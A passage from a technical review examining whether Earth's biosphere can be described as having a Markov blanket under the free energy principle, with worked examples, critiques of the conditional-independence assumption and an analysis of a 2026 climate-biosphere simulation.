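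These are lists of influences, whereas a Markov blanket consists of variables whose values someone could record. If every incoming influence counts as sensory by definition, no observation could reveal one that bypasses the blanket. A testable version would need measurable quantities, such as the height of the tide at certain ports or the amount of ash in the air.

Some of the items also have the wrong causes for their role. Molten iron moving in the core generates the Earth's magnetic field. The core is external in this scheme, so an external state directly drives an active one. Gravity has a similar problem, because most of the Earth's mass lies below the layer that Montgomery and Hipólito call the biosphere. The magnetic field and gravity would be almost the same if the Earth were lifeless, so neither is a way for living things to act on their surroundings.

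Montgomery and Hipólito give the atmosphere all four roles: internal, external, sensory and active. Most of it is internal because it lies within 100 miles of the surface. The outer atmosphere is external, but in the caption to their diagram the whole atmosphere is external. The composition of the air is sensory, and a later passage gives the greenhouse effect as an example of an active state. The same passage also lists the number of living organisms as active, although organisms are supposed to be central to the interior. Parts of a large object can have different roles, as they do in a cell, but each variable needs exactly one role before we can ask whether the inside and outside are independent.

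Montgomery and Hipólito might not regard this as a serious fault. They accept that the biosphere is continuous with the rest of the cosmos, and they call blankets epistemic tools, comparable to dividing the land into countries and continents. They say their approach can be useful, not that it is the best one. But they also state that Gaia meets the conditions for an active inference treatment, including conditional independence between inside and outside. That claim can be false even if the blanket is a useful tool.

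### Biomass, temperature and carbon dioxide

The 2026 partition is the only one of the three with an equation for every variable. Rubin and colleagues took an existing climate model, noted which variables appear in which equations, and assigned the roles to match:

- Temperature rises with net solar radiation and with carbon dioxide, and falls as the planet loses heat to space.
- Biomass grows fastest at one best temperature, up to a fixed maximum.
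- Carbon dioxide comes from volcanoes at a constant rate. The weathering of rocks removes it, faster when the planet is warm or has more biomass, and so does the burial of dead organic matter.
- Net solar radiation depends on temperature, because a cold planet has more ice and ice is bright.

Biomass and radiation don't appear in each other's equations, so biomass can be internal and radiation external. Biomass does not appear in the equation for temperature, which can therefore be sensory, and radiation does not appear in the equation for carbon dioxide, which can be active. The last equation moves net radiation, R, towards the value

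R = (S₀ / 4) × (1 − α(T)),

where S₀ is the solar constant, the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, and α(T) is the albedo at temperature T. The division by four is there because a sphere has four times the area of the disc of sunlight that it intercepts. With the model's solar constant of 1,370 watts per square metre and standard albedos of 0.62 for an icy planet and 0.30 for an ice-free one, R is about 130 watts per square metre in the first case and 240 in the second.

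In the original climate model, temperature determined the radiation R exactly. This would have made the blanket trivial, because once the temperature was known, biomass could add no information about R, and the biosphere would have had nothing to infer. Rubin and colleagues therefore made R a separate variable that approaches the formula's value over about a tenth of a year, with random fluctuations. They call this a "mathematical expediency", since a real surface reflects light without such a delay.

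The paper treats the radiation at the surface, rather than the Sun, as the external state because the biosphere can act on the radiation. The solar constant stays fixed during a run, so, oddly, the biosphere's "environment" changes only through random fluctuations and the effect of the Earth's own temperature on its ice.

The model represents the slow ocean of the 2020 scheme only through the surface's heat capacity. This is set at 1.2 × 10¹⁰ joules per square metre per degree, about that of a layer of water nearly three kilometres deep. An extra watt of heating per square metre would take about 380 years to warm this layer by one degree, even if none of the extra heat escaped. In the real ocean, the surface warms well before the depths, so one temperature cannot represent both.

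Albedo has also moved from the active states, where in 2020 it let life affect the planet's energy balance, to the external state, where only ice affects it. Rubin and colleagues mention in their introduction that life may have cooled the Earth through a more reflective surface and through sulphur compounds that brighten clouds, but their equations include neither effect.

### Sunlight on leaves and leaves in sunlight

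Plants, algae and some bacteria use sunlight directly; it does not have to change the temperature or the carbon dioxide in the air first. *Understanding the Earth as a whole system* (2020) traces energy from solar radiation through photosynthesis to life, food and humans, and *Revisiting the Gaia Hypothesis* (2011) describes photosynthetic life as "directly tapping radiation". Montgomery and Hipólito also mention that the Sun powers photosynthesis.

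Sunlight acts directly on plants, so an external state influences an internal one, which the 2020 and 2026 partitions both forbid. If two summers have the same temperature and carbon dioxide, but one is much cloudier and its plants grow less, someone who knows the temperature and carbon dioxide can still learn about the sunlight by measuring the plants. The problem is most obvious in the 2020 partition, because photosynthesis is a metabolic rate and responds to light within seconds. Biomass responds more slowly because it accumulates over years.

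The influence also runs the other way. Suppose that 200 watts of sunlight per square metre fall on a dark forest that reflects 10 per cent and a neighbouring grassland that reflects 20 per cent. The forest absorbs 180 watts and the grassland 160. If fire turns the forest into grassland, net radiation falls by 20 watts as soon as the grass has grown, before any change in temperature. In the 2026 partition, this means that an internal state has directly altered the external one. The 2020 partition handles this case better, because albedo is an active state there and life is allowed to influence it.

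Daisyworld, the best-known example of planetary self-regulation, would not fit the 2026 partition. Its daisies would be internal and the net radiation external, but the daisies act directly on that radiation, which the partition does not allow.

Vegetation also affects climate in ways that do not involve carbon dioxide. *Earth system feedbacks*, a textbook chapter on land and climate, separates the effects of greenhouse gases from biogeophysical ones, such as changes in albedo and evaporation from land. Evaporation cools the surface, so plants, which are internal states, directly influence temperature, a sensory state, and a Markov blanket does not allow this. Methane creates the same problem for the 2026 partition, because microbes produce it and it warms the planet without acting through the carbon dioxide variable. The broader "greenhouse effect" of the 2020 partition can include methane.

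How much this matters depends on the size of the effects and the timescale. Over thousands of years, nutrients, water and temperature may limit growth more than light does, so the link from sunlight to biomass could be weak enough to ignore. The 2026 simulation cannot show whether it is, because its equations leave the link out. Rubin and colleagues could find out by adding a light term to the biomass equation and a vegetation term to the albedo, then measuring how much biomass and radiation still statistically depend on each other once temperature and carbon dioxide are known.

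A different partition would remove both links. The Sun would be external, the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere would be sensory, and albedo would be active along with the greenhouse gases. Plants could then respond directly to sunlight, which life cannot alter before it arrives. Montgomery and Hipólito's summary of the 2020 scheme is already closer to this partition, because it describes the external states as changes in "space weather", not as radiation at the surface. But nothing that life does affects the Sun, so the biosphere could no longer act on its external state. Rubin and colleagues chose surface radiation because the biosphere can act on it. Even a lifeless body such as the Moon could also have much the same kind of blanket, since it receives sunlight and reflects some of it.

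### Where people fit

None of the four roles in the 2020 partition is specifically for humanity. People's metabolism would count among the biosphere's metabolic rates, and their emissions would appear as a change in the greenhouse effect. But a power station has no metabolism in the usual sense, and *Revisiting the Gaia Hypothesis* puts human activity at almost 50 terawatts, compared with about 150 for the productivity of the biosphere. An internal state that included only biological metabolism would leave out a flow of energy about a third as large as the one it included.

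Montgomery and Hipólito place humanity inside Gaia as a smaller system with its own blanket, and they ask why people do so little about climate change when they know it will harm them. They argue that, under the free energy principle, this knowledge should lead to action. They attribute the inaction to an imbalance between humanity's sensory and active states, which they call "biophilia deficiency syndrome", after the supposed human tendency to love other living things. They compare it to Parkinson's disease. On the active inference account of that disease, patients have difficulty starting to move because they cannot disregard the evidence that they are still, and Montgomery and Hipólito suggest that societies are stuck in a similar way. The treatments they propose include teaching that connects people with their local ecosystems, in addition to national and international climate commitments.

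The diagnosis treats humanity as one agent with one set of beliefs. A more ordinary explanation for inaction is that a country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost while every country shares the benefit, so each can understand the danger and still do little. Montgomery and Hipólito also say that doing nothing is the optimal response for a system that attends to the wrong evidence. If the principle is compatible with both action and inaction, inaction can't be evidence that something has gone wrong inside a blanket.

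The 2026 model contains no people. Volcanoes are its only source of carbon dioxide, and biomass only removes the gas. Counting people as biomass would hardly change the total and would give them the wrong effect, because more biomass means less carbon dioxide in this model.

Giving humanity its own variable would also be difficult. People who clear a forest reduce the biomass, which is internal, and change the albedo of the land, which is part of the external state. In Friston's equations, only sensory and active states may directly influence both internal and external states, so humanity would have to belong to the blanket. It could not be a sensory state, because those may not respond directly to internal states, and people respond to poor harvests and shrinking fish stocks. It could not be an active state either, because those may not respond directly to external states, and farmers and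 solar power companies respond to sunlight. Since a single variable has no permitted role, researchers could divide humanity into several, such as emissions, farmland and drained wetland, but each would need the same check. According to *Earth system feedbacks*, draining a wetland releases carbon dioxide but reduces methane. These changes have opposite effects on the climate, and the 2026 partition has a place for only one of them.

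## Whether missing causal links guarantee a Markov blanket

Even if one of these partitions worked, so that life and sunlight didn't directly influence each other, the second step of the argument would still require them to be independent given the blanket. Missing causal links don't guarantee this if "given the blanket" means given its value at a single moment.

Missing causal links do guarantee a Markov blanket in a diagram without loops, like the lake example, where each variable has a single value. But a variable in an equation of motion has a new value at every moment. Someone who measures a pond's temperature today doesn't learn what it was last week, and the life in the pond may still be responding to that earlier temperature.

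### A three-variable example

Let η be the air temperature above a pond, b the water temperature and μ the number of bacteria in the water, each measured in suitable units as a deviation from its average. Air warms or cools the water, and the water temperature affects the bacteria:

dη = −η dt + √2 dW₁

db = (−b + kη) dt + √2 dW₂

dμ = (−μ + kb) dt + √2 dW₃

Each variable drifts back towards its average while independent random kicks, the dW terms, push it away. k is the strength of the two influences. Air and bacteria never affect each other directly, so b has the position of a sensory state in Friston's scheme.

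In a steady state the variances and covariances stay constant, so each one's rate of change is zero. This gives six equations, which we can solve from the top down:

| Quantity | Rate of change, set to zero | Solution | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Var(η) | −2 Var(η) + 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cov(η, b) | −2 Cov(η, b) + k Var(η) | k/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Var(b) | −2 Var(b) + 2k Cov(η, b) + 2 | 1 + k²/2 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
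| Cov(η, μ) | −2 Cov(η, μ) + k Cov(η, b) | k²/4 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Cov(b, μ) | −2 Cov(b, μ) + k Var(b) + k Cov(η, μ) | k/2 + 3k³/8 | 0.875 | 11.625 |
| Var(μ) | −2 Var(μ) + 2k Cov(b, μ) + 2 | 1 + k²/2 + 3k⁴/8 | 1.875 | 35.875 |

The steady-state distribution is Gaussian, so air and bacteria are independent given the water temperature only if their covariance given b is zero. That covariance is

Cov(η, μ | b) = Cov(η, μ) − Cov(η, b) Cov(b, μ) / Var(b) = −(k⁴/16) / (1 + k²/2).

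The covariance of η and μ given b is zero only if k is zero. For k = 1, it is −0.042. Dividing this by the product of the standard deviations of η and μ given b (the square roots of 0.833 and 1.365) gives a partial correlation of −0.04. For k = 3, the covariance is −0.92, the variances are 0.591 and 11.30, and the partial correlation is −0.36.

The sign is negative because the number of bacteria depends on past water temperatures as well as the current one. If the water is at 15 °C on a day with warm air, it has probably been heating up, so it was colder a few days ago and the bacteria are still scarce. If it is at 15 °C on a day with cold air, it has probably been cooling, and the bacteria are still abundant. The air temperature therefore helps predict the number of bacteria even when the water temperature is known.

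The effect is small enough to miss when k = 1. A researcher would need about 5,000 independent measurements to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level, but only about 60 when k = 3.

### How rarely the condition holds

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, noticed that Friston's early work defined a blanket by missing influences and later work defined it by conditional independence, but nobody had shown that the two definitions agree. They tested this on linear systems with four variables, one each for internal, external, sensory and active states. They removed the direct links between internal and external states, varied the strength of one remaining influence, and found that conditional independence held only at a few isolated values, which a random choice would almost never hit. In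 their worked example, where every permitted influence has strength −2/3, the partial correlation between internal and external states is about 0.15.

They also found the reverse case, a system that has an exact blanket even though inside and outside influence each other directly, because the effects cancel. So even perfect data showing conditional independence would not prove that the direct links are missing.

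Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied linear systems of any size in which the influences are weak. If we ignore all products of influences, the blanket holds. It usually fails once we include products of two, because the dependence between inside and outside then contains the terms

C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa,

where C_ηs is the strength of the sensory states' influence on the external ones, and so on. The first term is non-zero when the same sensory state acts on both sides. Both sides then retain traces of its earlier values, which its present value doesn't reveal. If we rearrange the pond example so that b drives both η and μ with k = 1, the partial correlation is 0.20, five times as large as before.

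They found that a blanket still exists when the terms happen to cancel, when weak influences run in a loop from each group of states only to the next, or when every influence between the groups is matched by an equal one in return. Aguilera and colleagues concluded that the theory's requirements hold only in "a very narrow space of parameters", and that living things mostly lie outside it because their exchanges with their surroundings are lopsided.

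Friston replied that linear models describe living systems poorly, so Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues tested two nonlinear models in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022). The first was a pair of linked Lorenz systems, in which Friston and others had reported a blanket after approximating the steady state by a Gaussian distribution. From ten million simulated trajectories, Aguilera and colleagues estimated the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the inside and outside share once the blanket is known. The estimate was clearly above zero for the linked pair and close to zero for an unlinked pair. Their histogram had about 244 million cells, far more than the number of trajectories, so the contrast between the two pairs is more trustworthy than the size of either estimate.

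The second was an Ising model, a network of units that each switch between two states under the influence of their neighbours. With only six units, they could calculate the probabilities exactly for 10,000 random sets of influences. When the influences were equal in both directions, the system was in equilibrium and had an exact blanket. When they were unequal, the blanket became less exact as the system moved further from equilibrium, and it was least exact near a transition between order and disorder. This is a difficulty for a theory about life, since living things exist only away from equilibrium, but six units are very few and a larger network might behave differently.

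Both groups of critics also questioned what would follow from an exact blanket. The 2013 version of the theory attached a belief about external states to each internal state. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems with blankets in which no such belief could generate the motion the theory predicts, and others in which the belief could do so but was arbitrarily far from the correct distribution. Newer versions avoid these counterexamples by attaching the belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket. However, that state depends only on the blanket, and an actual internal state can't predict external states better than the blanket does. The pond lacks an exact blanket when k = 1, but air temperature still correlates more strongly with the water (0.41) than with the bacteria (0.18).

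Aguilera and colleagues added that a synchronisation map exists in many linear systems whether or not they have a blanket, so finding one is not evidence of a blanket. According to the theory, the system's average motion for each blanket state points towards lower free energy. They objected that averaging discards how the system arrived at that state. In one of their examples, the system spirals towards a resting point while its average motion points away from it.

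### The case for approximate blankets

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accept that missing causal links and conditional independence are separate conditions. They say that the principle applies only to systems that meet both, and that early versions did not make this explicit. With this reply, they defend the principle, but anyone who applies it to a biosphere now has to show conditional independence as well as list the missing links.

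They then looked for systems that meet both conditions. The motion of a system in a steady state has two parts. One moves the system towards more probable states, and the other, called solenoidal flow, circulates it among states without changing their probabilities, as in the predator and prey cycle described earlier. Friston and colleagues obtain a blanket by ruling out solenoidal flow that links internal or active states to external or sensory ones.

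Biehl and colleagues had pointed out a problem with the strictest version of this rule, which turns the four groups into a chain running from external to sensory to active to internal. Sensory states then no longer act directly on internal states, and it is doubtful whether "sensory" is still the right name for them. Friston and colleagues reply that the chain may be common where influences have a short range, as in a cell whose membrane lies over its filaments. They also offer a looser version that keeps the direct influences.

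Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out the exact condition for systems with a Gaussian steady state. If internal states have no direct influence on external ones, there is a blanket exactly when

Σ Q_ηi H_iμ = 0,

where i runs over every variable except the external ones. Q_ηi measures the circulation between the external states and variable i. H_iμ measures the dependence between i and the internal states when all the other variables are known. Without circulation, every term is zero and missing links do guarantee a blanket. In the pond, influence runs one way only, which creates circulation, and the terms don't cancel.

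Heins and Da Costa concede there is no general guarantee, but argue that the condition becomes easy to meet in large systems. If each variable interacts with only a few others, most of the numbers in the sum are zero, and two lists of mostly zeros rarely have non-zero entries in the same place. For instance, if each list has five non-zero entries in random positions, the chance of no overlap is 19 per cent for lists of 20 numbers and 98 per cent for lists of 1,000.

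The positions would not be random in a real ecosystem, though. Both the variables that circulate with the outside and those most closely tied to the inside are near the boundary, so an overlap is more likely than the calculation suggests. Heins and Da Costa leave checking the condition in realistic models to future work.

Another reply is to accept approximate blankets. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, argues that we should expect them almost everywhere in systems with many variables, because so many pairs of variables have little effect on each other. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) describes the accompanying "blanket index", which is zero for an exact blanket and measures how far a system has moved towards one in which everything affects everything else.

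Treating a partial correlation of 0.04 as zero would do no harm in most ecological work, but researchers have to decide how large an index is acceptable and show that the later steps still hold despite the error. If nearly every large system has a weak blanket, then finding one around the biosphere doesn't distinguish it from a lifeless planet with many parts.

### Self-replicating spots

The most direct test so far, Pearson's (2026) *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, uses a system with over two million variables to simulate two chemicals that react and spread across a surface. One chemical makes more of itself by consuming the other, and it gathers in spots that grow, divide, compete for the other chemical and sometimes die. These spots are about as lifelike as a simple chemical system gets. Each chemical acts only on its immediate surroundings,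 which should favour blankets.

Pearson measured the average concentration in the core of each spot and in a ring just outside it, in about 96,000 observations from one long run. Before accounting for any blanket, the two averages shared 0.075 nats of information. A nat is a unit of information, and the pond with k = 3 has a conditional mutual information of 0.07 nats. Pearson then tried two candidate blankets. Knowing the concentrations at the spot's edge lowered the dependence to 0.061 nats, while knowing the net flow of each chemical across the edge raised it to 0.130 nats.

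The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so once an observer knows the flow, a high concentration inside implies a high one outside. In the lake example, knowing that fish are scarce linked zooplankton and fishing in the same way. Flows of energy and carbon are obvious candidates for a biosphere's boundary, but this result is a reason not to choose them merely because they cross it.

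A thicker boundary separated the spot from its surroundings better. Pearson combined a band of the surrounding surface with the flow to form this boundary, then measured the remaining dependence between the spot's core and a ring beyond the band. The spots had a radius of about 21 pixels, and for comparison Pearson repeated the measurement with discs of the same size placed where there was no spot.

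| Dependence in nats | No band | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Empty discs | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The small negative values are noise in the estimates. A band about as thick as the spot's radius screens the inside from the outside almost perfectly. But the empty discs need an even thinner band, so the screening comes from how chemicals spread, not from anything special about the spots. Heins and Da Costa were right to expect short-range influences to produce something like a blanket, but it is not thin or unique to lifelike things.

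Pearson tested one setting of one model, summarised each region by averages, and left out the random fluctuations that Friston's equations assume. Pearson also looked only at single instants, and notes that a blanket may apply more naturally to a system's history.

### Conditioning on the whole history

The bacteria in the pond depend on past water temperatures, so an observer could ask for all of them instead of just today's. The third equation has the solution

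μ(t) = e^(−t) μ(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−u)) [k b(u) du + √2 dW₃(u)].

If the record of b goes back indefinitely, the first term vanishes. The record then determines everything on the right-hand side except the kicks dW₃, which are independent of the kicks to air and water. Given this record, air temperatures therefore provide no further information about the bacteria, at any time and for any k. The example has an exact path-based blanket, although it has none at a single moment.

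If the record starts at time zero, some dependence can remain through the bacteria's starting number. That number's contribution shrinks by the factor e^(−t), to about 5 per cent of its initial size after three units of time.

The same holds for Friston's four equations in general, provided that the random fluctuations are independent and the external and internal states start out independent given the blanket. The probability of a complete history then splits into one factor containing the external and blanket histories and another containing the internal and blanket histories. This depends on the separation between sensory and active states. If η and μ both acted directly on b, the history of b would reflect their combined effect, and given that history, learning one would give information about the other.

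Virgo, Rosas and Biehl made this case in *Embracing sensorimotor history* (2022), arguing that there is rarely a reason to expect independence given the present sensory and active states, but that it follows under mild assumptions given their history. Proponents of the principle have moved toward the same view. Da Costa writes in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023) that a blanket over trajectories has turned out to be the proper way to define a thing's boundary. According to the "sparse coupling conjecture", a path-based blanket also implies an ordinary one if the system is nonlinear enough and has enough variables. Da Costa cites only partial demonstrations of this. The pond is small and linear, so it doesn't refute the conjecture.

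Beck and Ramstead trace many of the objections to the field's earlier focus on static blankets. Their algorithm handles moving boundaries and uses paths, but these features address different problems. The pond's boundary never moves, yet its present state still fails to separate air from bacteria. The mathematics of path-based blankets is still developing. The central question of Sakthivadivel's *The nonequilibrium statistical mechanics of Markov interacting particles* (2026) is when inner and outer histories are independent given the boundary's history.

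Using histories requires a continuous record of every blanket variable instead of one set of measurements, and any gap in the record reintroduces some dependence. Some AI safety proposals compromise by using measures that cover one time step at a time. Histories also make the theory of inference harder to apply. A synchronisation map relies on the blanket's present value, but with a path-based blanket the best estimate of the air temperature depends on the whole record of the water temperature. The number of bacteria is a single quantity that weights the same record in its own fixed way, and this weighting is not guaranteed to be a good one for estimating the air temperature.

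Independence follows almost automatically from the partition when the blanket is path-based, so the second step of the argument adds little to the first. With an ordinary blanket, independence could be false even if the partition is correct. The air, water and bacteria satisfy the path-based condition, but so would air, water and a floating thermometer that responds slowly.

### A climate with slow oceans

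The ocean gives the climate a much longer memory than the pond has. Two planets could have the same surface temperature today while one is warming and the other is cooling. Their forests, soils and ice sheets would differ because these take decades to millennia to adjust. So an observer who already knew the present temperature and carbon dioxide could still learn something about the planet's life from its ice.

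Temperature also acts on both sides, since it affects living things and the ice that reflects sunlight. This arrangement raised the partial correlation to 0.20 in the earlier example. The size of the effect depends on how quickly each side responds. If the external state in that example responds ten times faster, with its own variability unchanged, the partial correlation falls to 0.07, because a fast variable retains little of the past. Sea ice that melts within a season would therefore produce only a small partial correlation, but an ice sheet that lasts for thousands of years could produce a much larger one, especially alongside soils that also change slowly.

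Strong feedbacks move a system further from having a Markov blanket. Tripling k in the pond raised the magnitude of the partial correlation from 0.04 to 0.36, and the Ising networks were furthest from having a blanket near a transition. If climates behave similarly, the present state of the blanket would come least close to making internal and external states independent near abrupt changes, such as the onset of a global glaciation, which is also when regulation by life would matter most.

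Adding deep-ocean temperatures to the blanket would help because they preserve some record of past surface temperatures, just as a band around Pearson's spots worked better than a thin edge. Using the whole history would remove the problem in principle, and Rubin and colleagues use a path-based blanket in their 2026 model. For the real Earth, the record would have to cover the centuries or more it takes for the ocean's starting state to stop mattering. Thermometer records are too short, and ice cores go back much further but blur together the years within each sample.

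Even a complete record of past temperature and carbon dioxide would not make life and sunlight independent, because plants and sunlight interact directly.

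## A 2026 simulation in which the biosphere tracks sunlight

Rubin and colleagues omitted the direct links between plants and sunlight from their simulation, so it shows how a biosphere would behave if their partition were correct. They adapted it from a model without random fluctuations that Nielsen developed in a 2008 master's thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Conceptual Modelling of Climate-Biosphere Interactions over Geological Time*.

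### The four equations

In the equations below, T is the surface temperature in kelvin, M is the total biomass as a multiple of today's, C is the fraction of carbon dioxide in the air and R is the net solar radiation in watts per square metre. C₀ is the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide, 280 parts per million.

Temperature, the sensory state, follows the planet's energy budget:

c dT/dt = R − 209.9 − 1.9 (T − 273.15) + 5.3 ln(C/C₀)

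The second and third terms are the heat the planet loses to space, which rises by 1.9 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. The last term is the greenhouse effect of carbon dioxide, and c is the heat capacity of the surface.

Biomass, the internal state, grows towards a limit and dies off at a constant rate:

dM/dt = [(1.27 − M) U(T) − 1] M, with U(T) = 5 exp(−(T − 298.15)² / 338)

U is the growth rate, which is highest at 298.15 K, or 25 °C.

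Carbon dioxide, the active state, has one source and two sinks:

m dC/dt = V − W exp((T − 285)/40) (C/C₀)^0.4 (1 + 5M) − B M

V is the output of volcanoes, the long middle term is the weathering of rocks, B M is the burial of dead organic matter, and m is the total amount of gas in the atmosphere. Living things speed up weathering. At today's biomass, weathering runs six times as fast as on a lifeless planet with the same temperature and carbon dioxide level.

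Net solar radiation, the external state, moves towards a value set by the albedo α:

dR/dt = 10 [(S₀/4) (1 − α(T)) − R], with α(T) = 0.43 − 0.16 tanh(π (T − 278.15)/15)

The albedo falls from 0.59 on an icy planet to 0.27 on an ice-free one. Nielsen used 0.46 where this formula has 0.43, and Rubin and colleagues give no reason for the change. In the original model, a living planet freezes if sunlight drops about 2 per cent below today's level. The lower albedo lets an ice-free planet absorb about 4 per cent more sunlight, which moves it further from freezing.

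Rubin and colleagues added independent random noise to each equation. Its strength is 0.1 for temperature and biomass, 0.001 for radiation and one ten-millionth for carbon dioxide, in each variable's own units per square root of a year. Without this noise, the equations settle at about 20 °C, with roughly 180 parts per million of carbon dioxide and slightly more biomass than today.

The model ran 100 times, for 200,000 years each time, in steps of a tenth of a year. The analysis used only the last 100,000 years of each run, so that the planet had time to reach a steady state first.

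### Estimating the synchronisation map

*Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) constructs a synchronisation map by finding a blanket state that goes with an internal state, then the external state that goes with that blanket state. Nobody can do this exactly for a model as nonlinear as this one, so Rubin and colleagues estimated the map from the runs:

1. Rescale every variable to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.
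2. Divide the ranges of temperature and carbon dioxide into 150 bins each, which gives 22,500 combinations.
3. For each combination, find the typical biomass and the typical radiation.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts typical radiation from typical biomass. This line is the estimated synchronisation map.
5. Apply the line to the biomass in a run, and compare the radiation it predicts with the actual radiation.

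A second line estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Together, the two lines turn each value of biomass into a bell-shaped distribution over radiation, which serves as the "belief" that the theory requires.

They found the typical values in two ways. The first takes the most common value from a histogram of all four variables, which has about 500 million cells. They report 20 million samples, although their run lengths and time step imply 100 million. Either number leaves most cells empty. The second takes the average in each temperature and carbon dioxide bin, which needs far less data. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* had used this averaging on a million draws from a Gaussian distribution with a known blanket.

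Rubin and colleagues also state that every combination of temperature and carbon dioxide has its own typical biomass, but carbon dioxide does not appear in the biomass equation, and biomass settles at the same value at 10 °C as at 40 °C, because both are 15 degrees from the best temperature for growth. Net radiation is about 238 watts per square metre at 10 °C and 250 at 40 °C, so no function of biomass alone can give the correct net radiation at both temperatures. The straight line works in ordinary runs because the temperature stays near 20 °C, where warming brings both more biomass and less ice.

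### How closely biomass tracks radiation

In the basic model, the correlation between inferred and actual radiation averages 0.882 across runs. Rubin and colleagues emphasise that the inferred radiation follows sudden rises and falls within single runs, as well as being right on average.

The 0.882 figure probably depends on smoothing. Near 20 °C, one degree of warming raises the biomass by about 0.007, while the random term in the biomass equation makes it fluctuate by about 0.03, so the biomass at a single moment should have a correlation of only about 0.2 with radiation. The 0.882 may come from a long-term average of biomass, such as the 100-year running mean shown in the paper, or from the typical biomass in each bin. If it comes from the typical biomass, the inferred radiation would depend only on temperature and carbon dioxide, not on the actual biomass at that moment.

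They also tried two larger models. The first has two kinds of biomass with different optimal temperatures, a rough stand-in for the different biospheres Earth has had. It reached a correlation of 0.951, but that figure comes from one representative run, so it is not directly comparable with the average of 0.882.

The second has separate temperatures, biomasses and radiation for high and low latitudes, which share one atmosphere. Tracking was much weaker, especially at low latitudes. Rubin and colleagues varied the best temperatures for growth and obtained their most balanced result with 16 °C at high latitudes and 22 °C at low ones. The correlations were then 0.412 and 0.148, so the inferred radiation accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation at high latitudes and 2 per cent at low latitudes. Tracking was probably weaker at low latitudes because warm regions have little ice, so their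 radiation hardly changes with temperature.

The straight line fitted the typical values about equally well in both larger models, with an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.819 for two biomasses and 0.832 for two latitudes. A model can therefore have a good synchronisation map but track very poorly. Since even two latitudes weaken the result this much, it may not hold in a model with a realistic map of the Earth.

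Rubin and colleagues then varied the solar constant to find where tracking breaks down. They state the limits differently in different parts of the paper:

| Part of the paper | Solar constant (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|
| Results | tracking survives from 1,340 to 1,610 |
| Discussion | tracking survives from 1,310 to 1,600 |
| Methods | values tried: 1,360 to 1,380, and up to 1,400–1,650 |

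The values listed in the methods do not reach either of the lower limits. The plotted correlations come from one run at each value. Numerical overflow counts as a breakdown, but it may reflect how a computer solves the equations as well as how the planet behaves.

They suggest that the range covers roughly the period from the early microbial biosphere to about 1.5 billion years in the future. The upper limit fits this, but the lower limit, 1,310, is too high. It is 96 per cent of the model's present value, and Nielsen calculates that the Sun was fainter than that as recently as 700 million years ago. The early microbial biosphere lived more than 2.5 billion years ago under a Sun at least 20 per cent fainter than today's, so the simulation does not address the faint young Sun that motivated the Gaia hypothesis.

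### Sunlight as a separate variable

The delay that Rubin and colleagues gave radiation for mathematical convenience is very short, and they leave the case without a delay for later work. Their simulation is already very close to that case. Radiation closes the gap to its formula value at a rate of ten per year, and each simulation step lasts a tenth of a year. In the standard numerical method they use, each step closes a fraction of the gap equal to the rate times the step length, which is 10 × 0.1 = 1. Radiation at each step therefore equals the value set by the previous step's temperature, plus noise.

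That noise is only about 0.0003 watts per square metre. One degree of warming near 20 °C changes the radiation by about 0.1 watts per square metre, roughly 300 times as much, and the temperature typically varies by about a degree. So nearly all the variation in radiation comes from temperature, through the melting and freezing of ice.

Rubin and colleagues describe the biosphere as inferring the causes of what it senses, with radiation as the hidden cause and temperature as the evidence. In the simulation, the temperature changes mainly because of its own random term, and both radiation and biomass then respond to it. Radiation also affects temperature, but near 20 °C this feedback is only about 5 per cent as strong as the heat loss that opposes it. The correlation therefore shows the biosphere tracking radiation that is more an effect of temperature than a cause of it.

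A fairer test would make sunlight vary independently, for example by letting the solar constant rise and fall over centuries. Temperature would then carry real information about the Sun, and one could measure how much of that information reaches the biomass.

### Constant volcanoes

The partition also depends on how the model treats volcanoes. They add carbon dioxide to the air from outside the biosphere, but Friston's equations do not let external states influence an active state directly. Rubin and colleagues avoid the conflict by keeping volcanic output constant, as Nielsen did, so it is part of the model's rules and doesn't need a place in the partition.

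This is reasonable for a run of 200,000 years, but not for the geological history the model is meant to explain. *Phanerozoic icehouse climates as the result of multiple solid-Earth cooling mechanisms* lists the release of gas from the solid Earth among the main controls on carbon dioxide over periods of 10 to 100 million years. *Future climate forcing potentially without precedent in the last 420 million years* attributes low carbon dioxide about 300 million years ago partly to weaker volcanic activity, faster weathering or both. The random term in the carbon dioxide equation can't represent such changes, because its value at each moment is independent of earlier values, while volcanism can stay weak for millions of years.

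One possible repair is to treat volcanic output as a second sensory state, since life has little direct influence on it and sensory states can act on active ones. The blanket would then contain a variable unrelated to sunlight, and testing it on the real Earth would require a record of past eruptions as well as of temperature and carbon dioxide.

### What the controls remove

Rubin and colleagues ran several altered versions of the model to test whether the tracking depends on life. The last column of the table below gives their published results. The temperatures are the values the altered equations settle to without noise.

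| Version | Settles at | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 20 °C | 0.882 |
| Life does not bury carbon | 21 °C | 0.835 |
| Life does not speed up weathering | 31 °C | 0.682 |
| Life does neither, but still responds to temperature | 32 °C | 0.742 |
| Life does neither, and ignores temperature | 32 °C | 0.001 |

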